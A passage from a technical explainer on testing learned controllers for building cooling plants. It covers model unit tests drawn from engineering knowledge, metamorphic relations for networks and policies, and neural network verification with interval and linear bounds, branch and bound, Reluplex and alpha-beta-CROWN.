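This is a measure of uncertainty about the prediction, and says nothing directly about whether the prediction responds to the action.

The standard deviation $\sigma$ across the networks can be a misleading measure of uncertainty when the task is to rank actions. Suppose five networks predict 300 kilowatts for one action and 302 for another, while the other five predict 310 and 312. The standard deviation is 5 kilowatts for each action, yet all ten networks predict 2 kilowatts less for the first. Now suppose five networks predict 300 and 302 and the other five predict 302 and 300. The standard deviation is only 1 kilowatt, but each action has the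 lower prediction in five of the ten networks. For ranking, the useful quantity is the spread of the difference $Q_k(s,a_1) - Q_k(s,a_2)$ across the networks, or simply the number of networks that rank each action first.

No version of this measure detects an error that all the networks share, because subtracting the mean cancels it. In the earlier example with three formulas for power, ten networks might learn different formulas, and their disagreement would then show that the logs are not enough to determine which formula is right. But if all ten rely on the load and ignore the flow, their disagreement will be small even though they are all wrong.

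A longer log of the same kind may not help. *A Safe and Data-efficient Model-based Reinforcement Learning System for HVAC Control* (2024) trained a model of a building on 10 to 1,200 days of data and tested it on the following 30 days. Errors persisted even with the largest dataset, because most of the data clustered around a few typical conditions. BCOOLER's penalty for uncertainty also could not have made up for a network that ignored its actions. If ten such networks give every pump setting the same mean and the same small $\sigma$, all the settings remain tied after the penalty is subtracted.

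## Unit tests drawn from engineering knowledge

Changing one input at a time shows whether a network responds to an action, but judging whether the response is right requires knowing what effect the change should have. For BCOOLER, Luo and colleagues got these expected effects from engineers and from the plant's records. They called the checks model unit tests, after the small tests that programmers write for single pieces of code. A programmer's unit test might give an addition function 2 and 3 and check that it returns 5. A model unit test changes one action input in a chosen state and compares the predicted effect with the expected one.

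### How the team built a test

Each test came out of a procedure with five steps:

1. An engineer names a relationship. One was that running too many chillers at a low load wastes energy.
2. The team looks for the size of the effect in the plant's logs, using only records in which other influences on power were similar. For the chillers, it took the records with an outdoor wet-bulb temperature between 55 and 60°F and plotted power against load. At about 200 tons, two chillers used more power than one. At 800 tons, two used less.
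3. The team picks a recorded state, for instance one with a low load and two chillers running.
4. It changes one action input, here from two chillers to one, leaves every other input alone, and runs the network on both versions.
5. It compares the difference between the two predictions with the difference in the logs.

Another test started from a state in which the chillers had a setpoint of 42°F. The team raised and lowered the setpoint by 0.5°F, recorded how the predicted energy use changed in several versions of the network, and compared the results with the expected change. A chiller does less work per unit of heat when it makes warmer water, so the direction of the change is known from physics and only its size has to come from the logs. Running fewer chillers can raise or lower energy use depending on the load, so a network that had learned that fewer chillers always save power would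 pass if it were tested only at 200 tons.

The filtering in step 2 matters a great deal. Suppose the logs contain these invented figures:

| Load | One chiller | Two chillers |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tons | 90 hours at 130 kW | 10 hours at 150 kW |
| 800 tons | 10 hours at 620 kW | 90 hours at 560 kW |
| Average over all hours | 179 kW | 519 kW |

Average power is 340 kilowatts higher when a second chiller is running. But with load held at 200 tons, the second chiller adds 20 kilowatts, and at 800 tons it saves 60. Load confounds the averages because the control rule starts another chiller when load rises.

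Filtering works only if both settings occur under the same conditions, which would never happen under a strictly deterministic rule. Where both do occur, there is usually a reason, and it can affect the comparison. For example, a rule-based controller waits before it stops a chiller, so the hours with two chillers at 200 tons may be mostly hours when the load had just fallen. The comparison would then include some of the effect of the falling load. The timing can also differ, because records of steady operation with one or two chillers describe a settled plant, while BCOOLER's network predicts the 15 minutes after a switch.

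### One score for dozens of relationships

The team ended up with a few dozen relationships and generated tests for them automatically, which soon produced too many to inspect by hand. It therefore combined them into one number. Let $\Delta_{d,r}$ be the expected effect for relationship $r$ in state $d$, and $\hat\Delta_{d,r}$ the effect that the network predicts. Then

$$\text{score} = \underset{r}{\text{mean}}\;\;\underset{d}{\text{mean}}\;\frac{|\hat\Delta_{d,r}-\Delta_{d,r}|}{n_r}$$

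and a lower score is better. The divisor $n_r$ puts kilowatts and degrees on a common scale. For most relationships, it was the standard deviation of the true trend. For energy use, the team chose a constant by hand, because most of the standard deviation there came from the weather. This score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new version of the network.

An average can hide a serious fault. The table gives more invented figures, for two networks and two relationships. The divisor is 20 kilowatts for power and 0.5°F for temperature.

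| | Expected | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, second chiller added at 200 tons | +20 kW | +10 kW | 0 |
| Power, second chiller added at 800 tons | −60 kW | −50 kW | 0 |
| *Normalised error, number of chillers* | | *0.5* | *2.0* |
| Peak water temperature, setpoint up 0.5°F | +0.5°F | +1.25°F | +0.5°F |
| Peak water temperature, setpoint down 0.5°F | −0.5°F | −1.25°F | −0.5°F |
| *Normalised error, setpoint* | | *1.5* | *0* |
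| **Score** | | **1.0** | **1.0** |

The scores are equal, but Model 2's output does not depend on the number of chillers, which is the fault the tests were meant to catch. Averaging over more relationships hides such a fault even more. With 30 relationships, an error of 2.0 on one adds less than 0.07 to the average.

A sign check tests only whether each predicted effect has the right direction, but that is enough to catch Model 2, which fails both checks that involve the number of chillers. Model 1 passes all four checks. However, a network that predicted a saving of 0.01 kilowatts instead of 60 would also pass, and the sign is mostly noise where the true effect is close to zero.

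A limit on the error of each relationship also helps, but absolute error has a quirk that makes it unsafe by itself. Model 1 overstates the effect of the setpoint by a factor of 2.5, so its error is 0.75°F. A network that ignored the setpoint completely would have an error of only 0.5°F. In general, any network that more than doubles a true effect does worse on this measure than one that misses the effect altogether, although its ranking of actions may still be right. (Its predictions for the sensor limits would be wrong, and near a limit that matters.)

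A better test checks the ratio of the predicted effect to the expected one, for example by requiring it to lie between 0.5 and 2 in nearly all states where the expected effect is large enough to measure. Model 1 would pass this test for the number of chillers but fail it for the setpoint, and Model 2 would do the reverse. Neither would be deployed until someone had investigated the failure. The average is still useful for choosing among networks that pass the test for every relationship.

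### What the failures led to

The early versions of the network ignored their actions and failed the tests outright. The team addressed this mainly by giving the network fewer inputs. Predicting water flow may need little more than the flow setpoint and a few readings near the pump, while predicting energy use needs almost every action. The team split the network into sub-networks, called towers, each with its own inputs and predictions. The towers came much closer to the expected effects than the original design did. More elaborate inputs calculated from the readings brought no major improvement.

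Removing inputs works because it forces the network to rely on those that remain, but it can also make the network's response the wrong size. In the earlier example, power was $0.6L + 0.05F$ for a load $L$ and a flow $F$, and the rule always set $F = 3L$. A network without the load as an input fits those logs perfectly with $0.25F$. It responds to the flow in the right direction, but it predicts that 200 more gallons per minute will add 50 kilowatts, when the true figure is 10. A sign check would miss this error, so the test has to check the size of the effect.

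The towers did not solve the problem with the condenser-water pumps, so the team trained the network only on BCOOLER's own data, which meant giving up about ten times as much data from the rule-based controller. This fix can't help the first network to take control, because a controller has to run the building before it can produce any data of its own.

Some of these changes increased the mean squared error. The team accepted the increase to get a network that had learned the effects of actions. This was reasonable because little of that error comes from differences between actions.

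Nobody measured whether better test scores led to better control. Luo and colleagues ran no ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time to see what difference it makes. Weather, load and equipment changed so much that two versions would have had to run side by side for longer than the trials allowed. BCOOLER used about 9 and 13 percent less energy than the rule-based controllers at its two sites, but those figures are for the whole system and don't isolate the effect of the tests. The tests very likely helped at the start, when they exposed networks that were useless for a search. It is much less certain that a network with a score of 0.8 saves more energy than one with a score of 1.0.

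The team chose inputs partly to improve the test results and then used the same tests to decide what to deploy. A network can therefore come to fit the few dozen listed relationships better than those nobody wrote down. Keeping some relationships out of the design work and testing them only before release would show how large this effect is. The best-documented test also concerns the number of chillers, which hand-written rules controlled in the live trials instead of the network.

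### Where the right answer comes from

In software engineering, a test oracle is a mechanism that decides whether an output is correct. Many programs have no oracle, or have one that is impractical to use, and *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the oracle problem. It is severe for value functions because a building's logs contain the return only for the action taken. In *MDPMORPH*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) accept that a learned agent has no definitive correct answer for each state-action pair.

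Conventional controllers have a milder form of the problem. Mandrioli, Shin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Testing CPS with Design Assumptions-Based Metamorphic Relations and Genetic Programming* that engineers usually write requirements for simple inputs, such as a sudden step in the target. In their example, one version of a drone's altitude controller reaches the new altitude after such a step, while another stops short of it and so breaks a requirement. When the target altitude varies arbitrarily, the requirement no longer applies, and both versions have the same average tracking error.

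BCOOLER's expected effects served as a partial oracle, but they can be wrong because an engineer may generalise too far. For example, an engineer who thinks mainly about cooling-tower fans may expect colder condenser water to raise the plant's power use. On average, BCOOLER chose colder condenser water than the rule-based controller, which used a fixed setpoint. In records with similar weather, load, supply temperature and number of chillers, the colder water was associated with lower total power. A test based on the engineer's expectation would have rejected a network that predicted this. A failed test is therefore a reason to investigate both the network and the expectation.

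Sensor readings can also be misleading. At one point a chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the main supply thermometer, so a setpoint of 47°F produced supply water at 45°F, the upper limit. BCOOLER learned to use this difference. A test requiring a predicted supply temperature of 47°F at that setpoint would have been wrong by 2°F, but a test requiring the prediction to rise 1°F for each degree added to the setpoint would still have been correct, because a constant error cancels when one prediction is subtracted from another.

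A confounded log is more dangerous, because the network learns from the same records that engineers use to write the test. Suppose the engineers in the pump example forget to filter by load. They find that each extra gallon per minute goes with 0.25 kilowatts, five times the true effect. The network without load as an input has learned the same 0.25, so it passes with zero error even though both it and the test are wrong.

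To catch such an error, the expected effect has to come from another source, such as a pump manufacturer's performance data or a short trial in which operators change the flow while the load is steady. Both sources cover only some relationships, and a trial disturbs the building slightly. The estimate also has a margin of error. If engineers estimate from the records that a second chiller saves 60 kilowatts, give or take 25, a test that rejects every prediction outside 55 to 65 will reject good networks.

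### Relations instead of answers

One way around the oracle problem is to test how outputs relate to each other. This is metamorphic testing, and the required relation is a metamorphic relation. Li and colleagues write it for a program $f$ as

$$R_i(x_1,\dots,x_n) \;\Rightarrow\; R_o\big(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)\big)$$

If the inputs are related by $R_i$, the outputs must be related by $R_o$. For example, a tester may not know the factorial of 50, but a factorial program's answer for 51 must be 51 times its answer for 50. If it isn't, at least one of the two answers is wrong. The original input is called the source test, and the changed input is called the follow-up test.

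BCOOLER's unit tests fit this pattern, with the size of the change taken from logs. Many useful relations don't require logs. Swapping all the readings and settings of two identical chillers should not change the plant's predicted power. Raising every chiller setpoint should raise the predicted peak water temperature, and raising them twice as far should raise it more. Engineers can check these relations in thousands of states without knowing the right prediction for any of them.

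Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, a tool for testing learned policies, stress that satisfying such relations is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. For example, a value network that ignores its actions satisfies the rule that a higher setpoint never lowers the predicted temperature, because its prediction never changes with the setpoint. Even proving the rule for every state in a range would not expose this fault. To catch it, the rule has to include a minimum response of the predicted temperature to a change in setpoint.

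Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots*, use a relation of this kind. They tested five models that turn camera images and a written instruction into the movements of a robot arm. When the target object moves by a distance $\|\Delta p\|$, the change in the arm's path, $d$, has to satisfy

$$\alpha\|\Delta p\| \le d \le \beta\|\Delta p\|$$

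The lower bound detects a robot that barely reacts, and the upper bound detects one that overreacts. For a cooling plant, the expected effect of a setpoint change could replace $\|\Delta p\|$, which gives the ratio test described above.

The other four relations changed the wording of the instruction, added an irrelevant object, altered the lighting, or told the robot not to do the task. The researchers applied all five changes to each of 1,864 simulated runs in which the robot had succeeded, producing 9,320 follow-up runs. For the three changes that should not have affected the robot's path, a run violated the relation if the distance between the new path and the old one exceeded a threshold. The researchers also used an ordinary check of whether the robot had completed its task.

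| Threshold | Follow-up runs that violated a relation | Share of these that also failed the ordinary check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 7,182 (77%) | 51% |
| 0.2 m | 4,510 (48%) | 56% |
| 0.3 m | 2,300 (25%) | 62% |

The number of violations is a poor measure of how faulty the robots were, because Valle and colleagues set the thresholds at roughly the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis, so about 80, 50 and 20 percent of the runs were bound to exceed them. The last column is more informative. Runs that violated a relation failed the ordinary check only somewhat more often than follow-up runs overall, 46 percent of which failed it. Some of the violating runs that passed had real faults that this check can't detect, such as collisions or needlessly long movements, while others may have taken a different path that was just as good. The tolerance for a building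 network should be based on the size of error that would change a decision, not on the spread of the network's own results.

The irrelevant object, placed 10 centimetres from the target, caused the most violations in 14 of 20 combinations of model and task at the loosest threshold. The equivalent test for a building changes an input that should have no effect. For example, predicted chilled-water flow should hardly move when only the cooling-tower setpoint changes. BCOOLER's neural-network towers can guarantee this by leaving out the irrelevant input.

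Relations can also come from the theory behind a controller. Many conventional feedback loops are designed on the assumption that the system is linear. Mandrioli and colleagues derive three relations from this assumption: adding two inputs adds their outputs, scaling an input scales its output, and delaying an input delays its output. From two recorded tests, they can build new tests of almost any shape, each with an expected result. They applied the method to systems from the car, drone and aircraft industries. A guided search found violations that were both real and non-trivial, while random inputs did not. A chiller plant's value function should not be linear, because machines start and stop, but the small loops that hold each setpoint are often approximately linear. An engineer could use these relations to check those loops, which a learned controller depends on.

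Industrial testers have also combined relations with logs, much as BCOOLER's team did. In *A Two-phase Metamorphic Approach for Testing Industrial Control Systems* (2022), Sudheerbabu, Ahmad and colleagues, including one at the equipment maker ABB, take the relations from a system's written requirements and the starting inputs from its execution logs. The first phase of testing explores where faults occur, and the second concentrates tests there. They demonstrated the method on a position control system.

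### Relations for whole policies

The tests so far examine single predictions. A policy can also fail over a series of decisions, where the oracle problem takes a different form. If the supply water gets too warm on the hottest afternoon of the year while one chiller is out of service, the controller may have made a mistake, or perhaps no controller could have kept the water cool enough. To determine this directly, we would have to find the best possible sequence of actions, which is usually far harder than running the test.

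Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, avoid this by comparing a situation with an easier version of it. If a policy does worse in the easier one, it has made an avoidable mistake there, since repeating its actions from the harder situation would have done at least as well. They tried this on three simple video games by making obstacles easier to avoid. Gross and colleagues used the same method on a policy that balances a pole on a moving cart. They reduced the pole's starting angle and found over 100 cases in which the policy balanced the pole from the larger angle but failed from the smaller one.

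For a building, the easier version could be the same simulated day with slightly cooler outdoor air. A controller that uses more energy on the cooler day has a fault somewhere. It is hard to be sure that a situation really is easier. For example, a large chiller may switch on and off repeatedly when the load is too low. A policy that does equally badly in both situations would also pass the test.

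*Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023) derives such relations automatically for classical planning problems, in which a formal model describes exactly what every action does. Chiller plants rarely have such a model. Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann (2026), in *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing*, compare a policy with earlier versions from its training. If an earlier version does better from some state, the final policy is not optimal there. This method needs no knowledge of the problem, and on planning tasks it was competitive with the best existing oracles. For a controller like BCOOLER, the earlier versions already exist, but the comparison needs a simulator that can start both policies from the same state.

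Another relation tests a decision by changing one action and letting the agent replan. In *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (2025), an agent plans a route of, for example, 20 steps. The tester replaces the fourth step with an unrelated action and lets the agent plan again from the resulting state. If the total is now less than 20 steps, the original plan was not the best. The same test would suit a controller that searches over a value function. In a simulator, the tester would force the controller to take its second-ranked action for one step, let it continue normally, and check whether the day's energy use falls.

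In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) evaluated agents that choose actions by their $Q$ values. They extracted simple rules from each agent's behaviour, such as not going north in Pac-Man when there is a wall to the north. They then used a metamorphic relation to extend each rule to similar situations, here the other three directions, forced the agent to obey the extended rules, and measured its reward. If the reward rose significantly, the agent had learned the right behaviour in one situation but missed it in another.

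The tests covered agents in six Pac-Man levels and five driving environments. Between 5 and 16 percent of the rule sets revealed a weakness, depending on the environment. The lowest figure is weak evidence, because a 5 percent significance threshold produces some positive results by chance. In three of the driving environments, randomly generated rules revealed more weaknesses than the metamorphic rules, which may have been poorly chosen there. The Pac-Man results are stronger. On the small level, combining the helpful rules raised the average reward from 1,024 to 1,269, whereas training for twice as long gave 1,018. A plant with several identical chillers has a similar symmetry. A network trained on many examples of chiller 1 carrying a light load, but almost none of chiller 3 doing so, may have learned the consequences only for chiller 1.

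### Using the same tests again

BCOOLER was retrained daily, so its test suite was useful only if it could run on each new version. A fixed suite also makes scores comparable over time. If the predicted effect of a second chiller was −50 kilowatts yesterday and is −5 today, something has probably gone wrong in the data or the training, even if nobody knows the exact effect.

Checking a new version against an old one is called regression testing. Li and colleagues automate it with nine general relations for learned agents. A relation may, for example, allow the outputs of two related tests to differ by up to some threshold. Their program sets the thresholds so that the current agent always passes and as many deliberately damaged copies of it as possible fail. With 80 damaged copies and 1,000 pairs of tests in three standard simulated tasks, the average relation detected 84 percent of the copies,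 and every copy failed at least one relation. But because the method treats the current agent as correct, it can only show that a later version has become worse. If the thresholds had been based on BCOOLER's first network, its insensitivity to actions would have counted as normal.

Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, build test suites that do not depend on any one policy. Each test is a starting state in a simple video game, and a policy fails if the game ends within ten steps. They run 15 trained policies on every test and keep it only if at least one passes, which proves that the test is solvable. Among the solvable tests, they prefer those that most policies fail and choose tests that cover different kinds of behaviour.

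They then ran the suites on 20 other policies. In the game Seaquest, the policies failed 61 percent of the tests selected in this way, compared with 50 percent of tests chosen because a single policy had failed them. The solvability check mattered even more. When the candidates came from an existing program that searches for failures of one policy, between 38 and 89 percent of the single-policy tests were known to be solvable, depending on the game. Many of the others may have been impossible for any policy, and failing an impossible test does not reveal a fault. A suite for a cooling plant could apply the same check in a simulator, keeping a difficult starting state only if some controller, perhaps the rule-based one, can stay within the limits from there.

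Only some tests in a suite can be reused in another building. The symmetry between identical chillers holds in any plant that has them, and warmer chilled water reduces a chiller's own power use in any plant. But the load at which a second chiller begins to save energy, and the amount it saves, depend on the machines. Engineers would have to work out these figures again from the new site's logs, with the same risk of confounding.

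## Proving properties of the network over ranges of states

BCOOLER's unit test for the number of chillers ran the network on recorded states with a load of about 200 tons and checked that adding a second chiller raised the predicted energy use. A network can pass such a test at 200 and 210 tons and still predict that a second chiller saves energy at 205. More tests narrow the gaps between tested loads but never eliminate them, whereas a verifier can cover every load in a range at once.

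### From a unit test to a property

Let $P(s,n)$ be the energy use that the network predicts in state $s$ with $n$ chillers running, and let

$$D(s) = P(s,2) - P(s,1)$$

be the extra energy for the second chiller. The property requires this to be positive for every state in an input set $X$:

$$D(s) > 0 \quad \text{for all } s \in X$$

The engineer chooses $X$, which might contain every state with a load between 100 and 300 tons, a wet-bulb temperature between 55 and 60°F, and all other readings within their normal ranges. The output condition is $D(s) > 0$.

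Verifiers turn this around and look for an exception. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, write the query for a network $f$ as

$$\exists\, x \in X : f(x) \in Y$$

where $Y$ is the set of forbidden outputs, here $D \le 0$. If such an input exists, it is a counterexample. If none exists, the property holds. Many verifiers report the first result as "satisfiable" and the second as "unsatisfiable", so for an engineer "unsatisfiable" is the good news.

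The simplest input set is a box, with a lowest and a highest value for each reading. A box that covers a range of weather usually also contains impossible weather, such as a wet-bulb temperature above the air temperature, and a counterexample there is irrelevant. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how to handle this in a leading verifier that accepts only boxes. The engineer moves the restriction to possible weather into the output condition, which here becomes "the wet-bulb temperature is above the air temperature, or $D > 0$".

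The condition $D > 0$, like the sign check in the unit tests, can be met even when the effect is far too small, so the ratio test is useful here too. If the expected effect is $e$, the engineer can require $0.5e \le D \le 2e$ and have the verifier check each bound separately.

Since $D$ uses the same network twice, the verifier has to analyze two copies that receive the same sensor readings but different numbers of chillers. The first version of VNN-LIB, the common file format for verification queries, could not express this, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) note in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Users could instead build one larger network that contains both copies and subtracts their outputs. Version 2.0 lets a query apply one network several times. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Daggitt, 2026) also gives the format a precise syntax and meaning,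 which the first version lacked.

### Exact solving

Most of these methods rely on the structure of the ReLU, the most common building block of neural networks. A ReLU takes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and outputs $\max(0, z)$, so it passes $z$ on unchanged when $z$ is positive (the ReLU is "active") and outputs zero when $z$ is negative (it is "inactive"). When the set of active ReLUs is fixed, the whole network is a linear formula.

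Consider a very small example. Let $x$ be the load in units of 500 tons, and suppose that the extra energy for the second chiller, in some suitable unit, is

$$D(x) = 2\max(0,\,x+0.3) - 3\max(0,\,x-0.2) - 0.1$$

The property is $D(x) > 0$ for all $x$ from 0 to 0.8, which means all loads up to 400 tons. The first ReLU is active throughout this range. The second switches on at $x = 0.2$, which leaves two cases:

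- For $x$ between 0 and 0.2, $D = 2x + 0.5$, which is at least 0.5.
- For $x$ between 0.2 and 0.8, $D = 1.1 - x$, which is at least 0.3.

Neither case contains a counterexample, so the property holds. If we widen the range to 1.2, or 600 tons, the second formula becomes negative above 1.1, so every load above 550 tons is a counterexample. In a real plant, the mistake would probably be in the property, because a second chiller starts to save energy when the load is high enough. An engineer who sees the counterexample should narrow the range before retraining the network.

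An exact solver does the same for networks with hundreds of ReLUs. One approach treats the network as a set of constraints and searches for values that satisfy all of them along with the forbidden output. Programs that do this are called satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers. Mixed-integer programming uses a switch $\delta$ for each ReLU, equal to 1 if it is active and 0 if not. If $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, these constraints force the output $y$ to equal $\max(0, z)$:

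$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge z, \quad y \le u\delta, \quad y \le z - l(1-\delta), \quad \delta \in \{0,1\}$$

The solver then minimizes $D$. Apart from rounding errors, both approaches are sound and complete, but they may have to try very many combinations of active and inactive ReLUs.

### Interval and linear bounds

It is often enough to show that $D$ cannot fall below some positive number, without finding its exact minimum. Interval bounds do this by passing a range through the network one operation at a time:

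| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 0.8 |
| $2\max(0,\,x+0.3)$ | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| $-3\max(0,\,x-0.2)$ | −1.8 | 0 |
| $D$ | −1.3 | 2.1 |

The lower bound of −1.3 is valid but too far below the true minimum of 0.3 to prove anything useful. The bound is this low because the calculation combines the first term at a load of 0 with the second term at a load of 0.8, although the load can't be both at once.

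Linear bounds avoid much of this error by keeping track of $x$. They replace each ReLU that might be active or inactive with two straight lines, one below it and one above:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0,z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The upper line is also what the mixed-integer constraints allow if $\delta$ can take any value between 0 and 1. In the example, $z = x - 0.2$ lies between −0.2 and 0.6, and the upper line works out as $0.75x$. Because the second ReLU has a negative weight, its upper line gives a lower bound for $D$:

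$$D(x) \ge 2(x+0.3) - 3(0.75x) - 0.1 = 0.5 - 0.25x$$

For $x$ up to 0.8 this is at least 0.3, which proves the property without treating the two cases separately.

The lower line matters when we want an upper bound, for instance to prove that the network never predicts an extra energy above 1. Substituting $\alpha z$ gives

$$D(x) \le 0.5 + 0.6\alpha + (2 - 3\alpha)x$$

The bound is 2.1 with $\alpha = 0$ and 1.1 with $\alpha = 1$, and neither is good enough. With $\alpha = 2/3$ the $x$ terms cancel and the bound is 0.9, the true maximum. Every value of $\alpha$ gives a valid bound, so a program can adjust $\alpha$ to find a tighter one. This $\alpha$ is the "alpha" in alpha-beta-CROWN, the verifier that Li, Zhong and colleagues describe.

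In a deep network, the program works backwards from the output. At each ReLU it picks the upper or lower line according to the sign of the weight, continuing until the bound depends only on the network's inputs. This takes about as much computation as calculating a gradient. But the gaps between the lines and the true ReLUs add up over the layers, and for a large network or a wide range of states the final bound may again be too loose to prove anything.

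### Branch and bound

A range that is too wide for a proof can be cut into smaller pieces. On a smaller piece more of the ReLUs stay active or stay inactive throughout, and the lines fit the others more closely. Branch and bound repeats this until the pieces are small enough. Li, Zhong and colleagues describe how alpha-beta-CROWN typically proceeds:

1. It searches for a counterexample by starting from many inputs and following the gradient towards a violation. If it finds one, it stops.
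2. It calculates linear bounds for the whole input set. If they prove the property, it stops.
3. Otherwise it splits the set in two and calculates bounds for each part. It discards the parts where the bounds prove the property and splits the others again, while continuing to look for counterexamples.

If no parts remain, the program has proved the property. If time runs out first, the answer is "unknown", and the property may be true or false. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at the same time.

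Better bounds reduce the number of parts. In the example, linear bounds needed no split, while plain intervals fail even after a split at 0.2. The left part then has a lower bound of 0.5, but the right part's is −0.9 because the calculation again uses two different loads in the two terms. Cutting the right part into six pieces, each 0.1 wide, succeeds, with a lower bound of 0.1 in the worst piece.

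With several inputs, the program also has to decide which one to split. It can choose the input with the widest range, or the one whose range multiplied by its coefficient in the linear bound is largest. The second rule usually works better because it favours inputs that affect the output. Verifiers can also split on a ReLU, treating its active and inactive cases separately. The "beta" in alpha-beta-CROWN refers to an efficient way to include those cases in the bounds. Splitting on ReLUs must eventually finish because a network has a finite number of them, but splitting the inputs may go on forever if the lowest value of $D$ is exactly zero.

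### Why a proof can take so long

Each ReLU that could be active or inactive can double the number of cases, so 300 of them can produce up to $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Each input split in half also doubles the number of boxes to check, so splitting five inputs gives 32 boxes and splitting all 62 of BCOOLER's inputs gives about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$.

A cleverer method might avoid this growth, but there is a reason to doubt that any method can be fast on every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that a verifier for ReLU networks could also solve a famously difficult logic problem called 3-SAT. That problem gives a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C" and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause with terms $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$:

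$$y = 1 - \max\big(0,\; 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)\big)$$

The result is 1 if at least one term is true, and 0 otherwise. Adding up the results for $n$ clauses gives $n$ only if every clause is satisfied. Asking a verifier whether the output can reach $n$ is therefore the same as asking whether the logic problem has a solution. (The full construction uses further ReLUs to keep each input close to 0 or 1.)

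This makes verifying ReLU networks NP-complete. No known method always solves such problems in polynomial time, though nobody has proved that such a method is impossible. The verifiers described here can all take exponential time in the worst case, because they fall back on splitting.

Typical cases can be much easier than the worst case. In the 2026 verification competition, four of the 13 programs gave the right answer for all 100 networks built from 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables.

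### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

The classic test case for these methods is a kind of value function used in ACAS Xu, a system that warns unmanned aircraft of possible collisions and gives them turning instructions. Its developers first solved a model of aircraft encounters to compute a large table of scores for the possible actions, with the lowest score marking the best action. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so they trained 45 neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes.

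Each network's inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. Its five outputs are the scores for "clear of conflict", which means no turn is necessary, and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude determine which of the 45 networks to use. Every network has 300 ReLUs. Comparing two actions takes only one copy of the network, because that copy outputs all the scores, whereas the same comparison takes two copies of BCOOLER's network.

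Katz and colleagues wrote a solver, Reluplex, that extends the simplex method, a standard technique for systems of linear constraints. It lets a ReLU's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU function, then corrects them. The solver split a ReLU into an active and an inactive case only after correcting it five times, which kept the number of splits low. After splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs, it could often determine whether each of the others was active or inactive.

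On eight simple queries with a limit of four hours each, Reluplex finished all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Two of the four general-purpose SMT solvers finished none and the other two finished two each, while the commercial optimizer Gurobi finished three. The researchers then tested ten properties of the aircraft networks. The table gives seven of them:

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
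| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, unresolved for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| If the other aircraft is straight ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | Each proved for 42 | 11 hours |
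| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | Proved for 1 | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | Unresolved for 1 | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was a weak left turn, the advice is the same again or "clear of conflict" | Violated by 1 | 11 hours |

The times exclude the unresolved cases. Reluplex proved the remaining three properties for one network each, in 6, 28 and 50 hours.

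The 35 networks that gave "clear of conflict" the worst score were behaving acceptably, and the engineers had written the property badly. These networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so after a turn they may advise another even if the other aircraft is far away. The last violation in the table was a real error, because the network's output differed from the lookup table it was supposed to reproduce, and the developers planned to retrain it. A building has no such lookup table, so its engineers would have to judge a counterexample with the same logs, manufacturer's data and trials that they use for unit tests.

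Katz and colleagues also tested whether small errors in the inputs could change the advice. For a chosen state, they let every input vary by up to $\delta$ and checked whether the same action always had the best score. One state passed for every $\delta$ they tried. The proof took 6 seconds for $\delta = 0.01$ and about four hours for $\delta = 0.1$, so widening the range tenfold in each direction made the proof take over 2,000 times as long. The equivalent property for a cooling plant is that the controller chooses the same action even if every thermometer is off by up to half a degree.

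Using two copies of a network, the researchers could ask the same question about all states at once rather than around a single state, but they managed this only for small networks. The chiller property also requires two copies, so it would have been difficult to check at that time too.

### Verifiers in 2026

The aircraft networks are no longer hard to verify. In the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues report, each program had 116 seconds to check each of 186 combinations of property and network. Three programs, alpha-beta-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, settled all of them, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a violation in 47. PyRAT took less than three seconds on each of the first 45 cases on the list, all of them proofs. These times exclude several seconds of startup time, and most of the programs ran on a graphics processor, which Reluplex did not use.

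Alpha-beta-CROWN won the competition overall and settled 94 percent of the 3,373 cases in the main part. Vibecheck came a close second. Its developers built it over two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code.

The size of a network is a poor guide to how hard a proof will be. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. For some of those properties, only one pixel could change, so the input set was very narrow. The same program settled only 38 of 60 cases for some much smaller image classifiers, which the organisers had chosen partly because earlier attempts had run out of time.

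Several other cases resemble the relationships that engineers check in a building:

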